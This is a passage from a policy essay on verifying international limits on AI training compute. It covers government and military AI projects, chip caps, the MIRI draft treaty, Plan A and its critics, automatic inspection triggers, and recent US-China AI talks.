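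A government could also bind its own project more directly than it can bind companies. Under the agreement Daley imagines, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. In its own project, a government could simply order staff to keep these records, and it could design the buildings for inspection from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project include a unit to develop technology for verifying international agreements, including controls built into AI chips.

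But a government can undo the limits it places on itself, as Congress did when it gave the President the power to refuse chemical weapons inspections. Officials under pressure to win a race could also close the verification unit or ignore its advice.

### Secrecy, military work and reluctant agencies

Some supporters of a government project want it because it would be more secretive. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that private laboratories are unable "for cultural and economic reasons" to adopt the security that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would require. It calls for a new data center with security designed in from the start. Measures meant to keep out Chinese spies would also make it harder to admit Chinese inspectors.

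Security and ease of inspection overlap in places, since tightly controlled connections help with both. The report's warning that nobody can add security at the last minute also applies to inspection equipment. If designers planned only for secrecy, they might later have to rebuild parts of the site before inspectors could use it.

Classification would make a government project harder to inspect. Scher and Thiergart expect AI code and model weights to be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons in some futures where states need verification. Inspectors could do without the weights, but a secret project might also classify the chip counts and schedules they do need. Governments can make exceptions for a treaty, however. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States exchanged lists of missiles and sites that they had previously kept secret.

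Military missions are harder to separate from civilian work. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Armed forces that helped pay for a government project would expect to use it, and each secret task would increase the danger of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. Private ownership no longer rules out secret military work, since eight companies have agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. But a company also has civilian customers, which gives it a reason to keep its military and civilian work separate.

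Agencies would probably resist inspection, and so would companies with trade secrets and investors to protect. But a company usually has to make its case to Congress or a court, while an agency can classify its reasons for resisting.

An official government project might also make it easier to hide a second one. A reader commenting on *AI 2040*, the July 2026 AI Futures Project post that launched Plan A, argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more computing and knowledge than outsiders have. A government could try this without an official project, but an official one would give it trained staff, suppliers and a cover story. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips. Other countries might notice if many of these experts suddenly left private companies,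 but would be much less likely to notice transfers between secret offices. This is a more serious objection than classification, because a treaty can require a government to disclose classified work but cannot reveal a team the government has hidden.

### Private laboratories are closed too

Foreign inspectors have no right to enter an American AI company, and even evaluators whom the companies invite see only part of the work. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier models, prepared a report with the participation of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had to show that each question was closely connected to the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only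 a small group at METR could see and discuss all of it. In one exercise, an employee spent three weeks hiding the progress of the work from his manager.

METR was assessing safety rather than counting chips, and the companies took part voluntarily. A treaty backed by law could require more. But frontier AI is clearly not open to inspection just because private companies run it, so the useful comparison is between the access a treaty would secure at private laboratories and at a government project.

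Under the INF Treaty, the United States opened the privately owned Hercules plant to Soviet inspectors around the clock, but backed away from inspections that might have exposed its intelligence agencies. This suggests that governments may be more willing to give up some of a company's privacy than their own secrets. The IAEA's visits to vaults at American nuclear weapons sites are evidence against this. A government AI project would probably be legally easier to open to inspectors but harder to open in practice, unless it excluded military and intelligence work.

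### Three ways to treat military clusters

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centers off sensitive military sites. This rule would keep inspectors away from unrelated secrets, and it would apply equally to company and government data centers. The Army's leasing program instead offers land on bases, which may appeal to developers because the plots are large and guarded. The rule also doesn't settle where military workloads would run.

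| Design | What inspectors could learn about military computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Only what satellites and other intelligence reveal | A single exempt cluster could break the limit |
| Separate military sites under a declared cap | The number of chips, but not their work | The cap has to be low, and inspectors must find any extra chips |
| Inspection of all large clusters | The number of chips and whether their work was allowed | Armed forces have to expose the most |

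Suppose again that a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An exempt cluster of 100,000 chips could then carry out a banned run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. To keep military chips from doing this within a given period, a cap would have to satisfy

**number of chips < training limit / (operations per chip per second × seconds in the period).**

A limit of 10²⁶ operations over one year works out to a cap of about 7,900 chips. Extending the period to two years halves the cap. Faster chips would lower it further, so negotiators would do better to cap total computing power and update the number of chips as the hardware changes. Algorithms also improve, so an army could eventually train a dangerous model with less computing than the cap allowed.

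### The draft superintelligence treaty

The most restrictive proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies have already exceeded the proposed limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

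Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need about 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and nearly five years to reach the threshold for the ban, which helps explain why the proposal can allow small clusters.

As worded, the ban on large clusters outside monitored facilities would apply to an army as well as a company. The proposal therefore belongs with the third design, and its low limits would be hard to combine with either of the other two. An exempt cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. To keep the armed forces below that total for a year, a cap would have to limit them to 79 chips, or about ten servers. Soldiers could still use existing models, but any large cluster that ran them would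 need monitoring. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is intolerable. A government that considered the danger much smaller would have little reason to open its military clusters on these terms, even with better monitoring equipment.

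### Plan A and its critics

Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), would let AI development continue under joint supervision by the United States and China. The two countries would together control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers. Each could send auditors to the other's centers. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the models, so the plan does not require a government AI project. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the monitoring equipment might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

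Planned Obsolescence explains that the plan would also make public almost everything a company's AI researchers could see, while model weights and customer data would stay protected. A laboratory working for the military could therefore keep its weights secret, but its training methods would become public.

The AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. As a worst case, it assumes that a government hides the rest and uses them to train a highly dangerous military AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But 1.5 percent can still be a lot of computing. A hypothetical country with ten million AI chips could hide 150,000, enough to carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. Plan A therefore depends on the hidden project falling far behind the monitored ones, rather than on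 preventing every large secret run.

If the plan can work with 1.5 percent of chips hidden, it might also work with a declared military reserve of similar size, which inspectors could count but not monitor. But the reserve would add to the hidden chips, so the unmonitored share would rise to 3 percent and the safety margin would presumably shrink. A full exemption for armed forces would defeat the plan, since either government could put any number of chips under military control.

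Friedman asks who would inspect infrastructure linked to the military. He thinks China is good at building and directing industry but poorly suited to auditing such infrastructure independently and disclosing it truthfully. He also rejects the claim that the system needs no trust, because each side would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules on classified information and the bodies that settled disputes. By his account, individual members of the Plan A team give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and about a 48 percent chance that it would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Algorism, a friendlier critic, also considers human conduct a weaker point than technology.

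Friedman would start with hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers, and managed access to declared civilian clusters. This would be much easier to negotiate and would give inspectors practice, but it would leave military clusters uninspected, so it could not reliably limit what either country trained. His approach works best as a first step for governments that want experience and some warning before they accept firm limits.

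Friedman also criticizes a proposal to host Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which is meant to deter cheating by letting each country destroy the other's chips in response. He warns that the arrangement could tempt one side to strike first in a crisis. The foreign sites would also be very poorly suited to classified work. Armed forces would want their own clusters at home, which would bring back the problem of exemptions.

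The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that Plan A has no procedure, beyond bargaining and threats, for deciding what to ban when the two governments disagree. A member of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but he argued that openness and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even without one. He may be right about disputes over research, where both sides could see the evidence. A dispute over whether a classified cluster falls under the agreement would be harder to resolve, because the host government would be withholding the evidence.

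Another objection in the same critique is that monitoring equipment could give governments physical access to almost everything people ask AI systems. An intelligence agency would object to a foreign monitor for a similar reason. Network taps that release only hashes would reduce the problem if both sides trusted the taps.

### Inspections that no government has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University propose letting monitoring data trigger inspections automatically. Their database covers 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, which contain 99 verification mechanisms. States inspected each other directly in 95 percent of bilateral cases. An international body supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of multilateral cases and 4.9 percent of bilateral ones. International inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

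They conclude from this that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, which would watch data centers remotely and visit them when something looked wrong. The figures show what negotiators chose but not which choice worked better, and several mechanisms may come from the same treaty. The figures also suggest that an agreement between only the United States and China would follow the bilateral pattern and send each country's inspectors to the other, which is the arrangement military officials have most reason to fear.

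The proposed system has three parts:

- a monitoring network that combines data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services with information that operators volunteer;
- visits to the most important facilities, either as a routine or after an anomaly or a state's request;
- automatic challenge inspections when computing data pass an agreed trigger.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful protector, so verification should not depend on a state's willingness to make an accusation. Russia's support for Syria fits this account, although fear of a failed search probably mattered too. An automatic trigger would help with both problems, because no government would have to make an accusation or face embarrassment for having made one if the search found nothing.

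False alarms would be a problem at military sites. If a country had 200 large clusters, each tested monthly with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, inspectors would visit about two innocent sites a month, or 24 a year. The draft treaty text *Article X* would normally allow only 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. Governments could require a remote check before each visit, but a host could use the extra time to delete files it had not already committed to keep.

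The triggers would not help with fully exempt clusters, because those clusters would supply no data. They would work better with a declared cap, where a trigger could be as simple as a site drawing more power than its declared chips need. If inspectors covered all large clusters, signs of undeclared training could also serve as triggers, but the host would have to supply more revealing data.

Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights. It describes the 1970s to the 1990s as the high point of independent inspection.

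### How better monitoring can increase the fear of spying

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because the software that detects a banned training run can also find secrets in apparently harmless compliance data. A series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. When analysts combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and supply-chain data, they may learn how fast a rival could mobilize its computing for war.

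The fear can then feed on itself:

1. The inspected state worries about what its data reveal, so it supplies less.
2. The other side becomes less certain that the state is complying.
3. Better analysis recovers some of the lost certainty, but also makes it harder to predict what else the data will reveal.
4. The inspected state prepares for the worst case, while the other side asks for more access.
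5. Opponents of the agreement in both countries cite the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more intrusive monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off shows how this could prevent a deal. In the earlier invented example, the safe maximum was 80 percent and the other side needed 60. If better analysis made the inspectors' knowledge worth 80 × *p* in an attack instead of 50 × *p*, the safe maximum would fall to 50 percent, which is less than the other side needs. But the same analysis might let inspectors reach the 60 percent they need from less data, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Daley gives reasons to expect the loop but does not measure it.

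His argument is most worrying for military clusters, where the unrelated secrets are most valuable. It also weakens the case for protecting a cluster's schedule by releasing it weeks late. The other side could store the data and analyze it years later with better AI, perhaps finding a pattern in how the cluster behaves before military operations.

As a remedy, Daley proposes *filterability*, which means that the monitoring system separates the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A device that sends out only an alarm comes close to this. He admits that nobody knows whether such a system can withstand a hostile government, and that no device can limit what spies learn from other sources.

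He also proposes joint tests before formal negotiations fix each side's position. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would require much shorter cycles of development and testing. It would also require fast detection, because discovering a banned training run after someone has copied the finished model would be too late to serve as a warning.

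Daley imagines a modest agreement that would require governments to declare large training runs and allow monitoring, but would not stop them from developing AI. He thinks even this is plausible only if neither government expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected to win outright would have little reason to warn its rival.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no inspections. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their officials held an AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments said they would continue the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And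 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the summit produced no major breakthrough. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but each government would decide what to report, and the other would have no right to check it.

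On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries can exchange testing methods without showing each other their models or data centers.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

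The promise would be extremely hard to verify. Inspectors could count every chip in a military data center without learning whether an officer had considered a target or just approved a machine's recommendation. To find out, they would need records of military decisions, which both countries guard more closely than the size of their computing clusters. A limit on training would be easier to check, but public accounts of the talks don't mention one, or any chip declarations, monitoring equipment or access to data centers.

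The dialogue could still prepare for these. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US government use the dialogue to develop verification measures with China. IFP also proposed that government and industry build a fully verifiable data center in the United States. The pilot tests that Baker and colleagues recommend could take place there.
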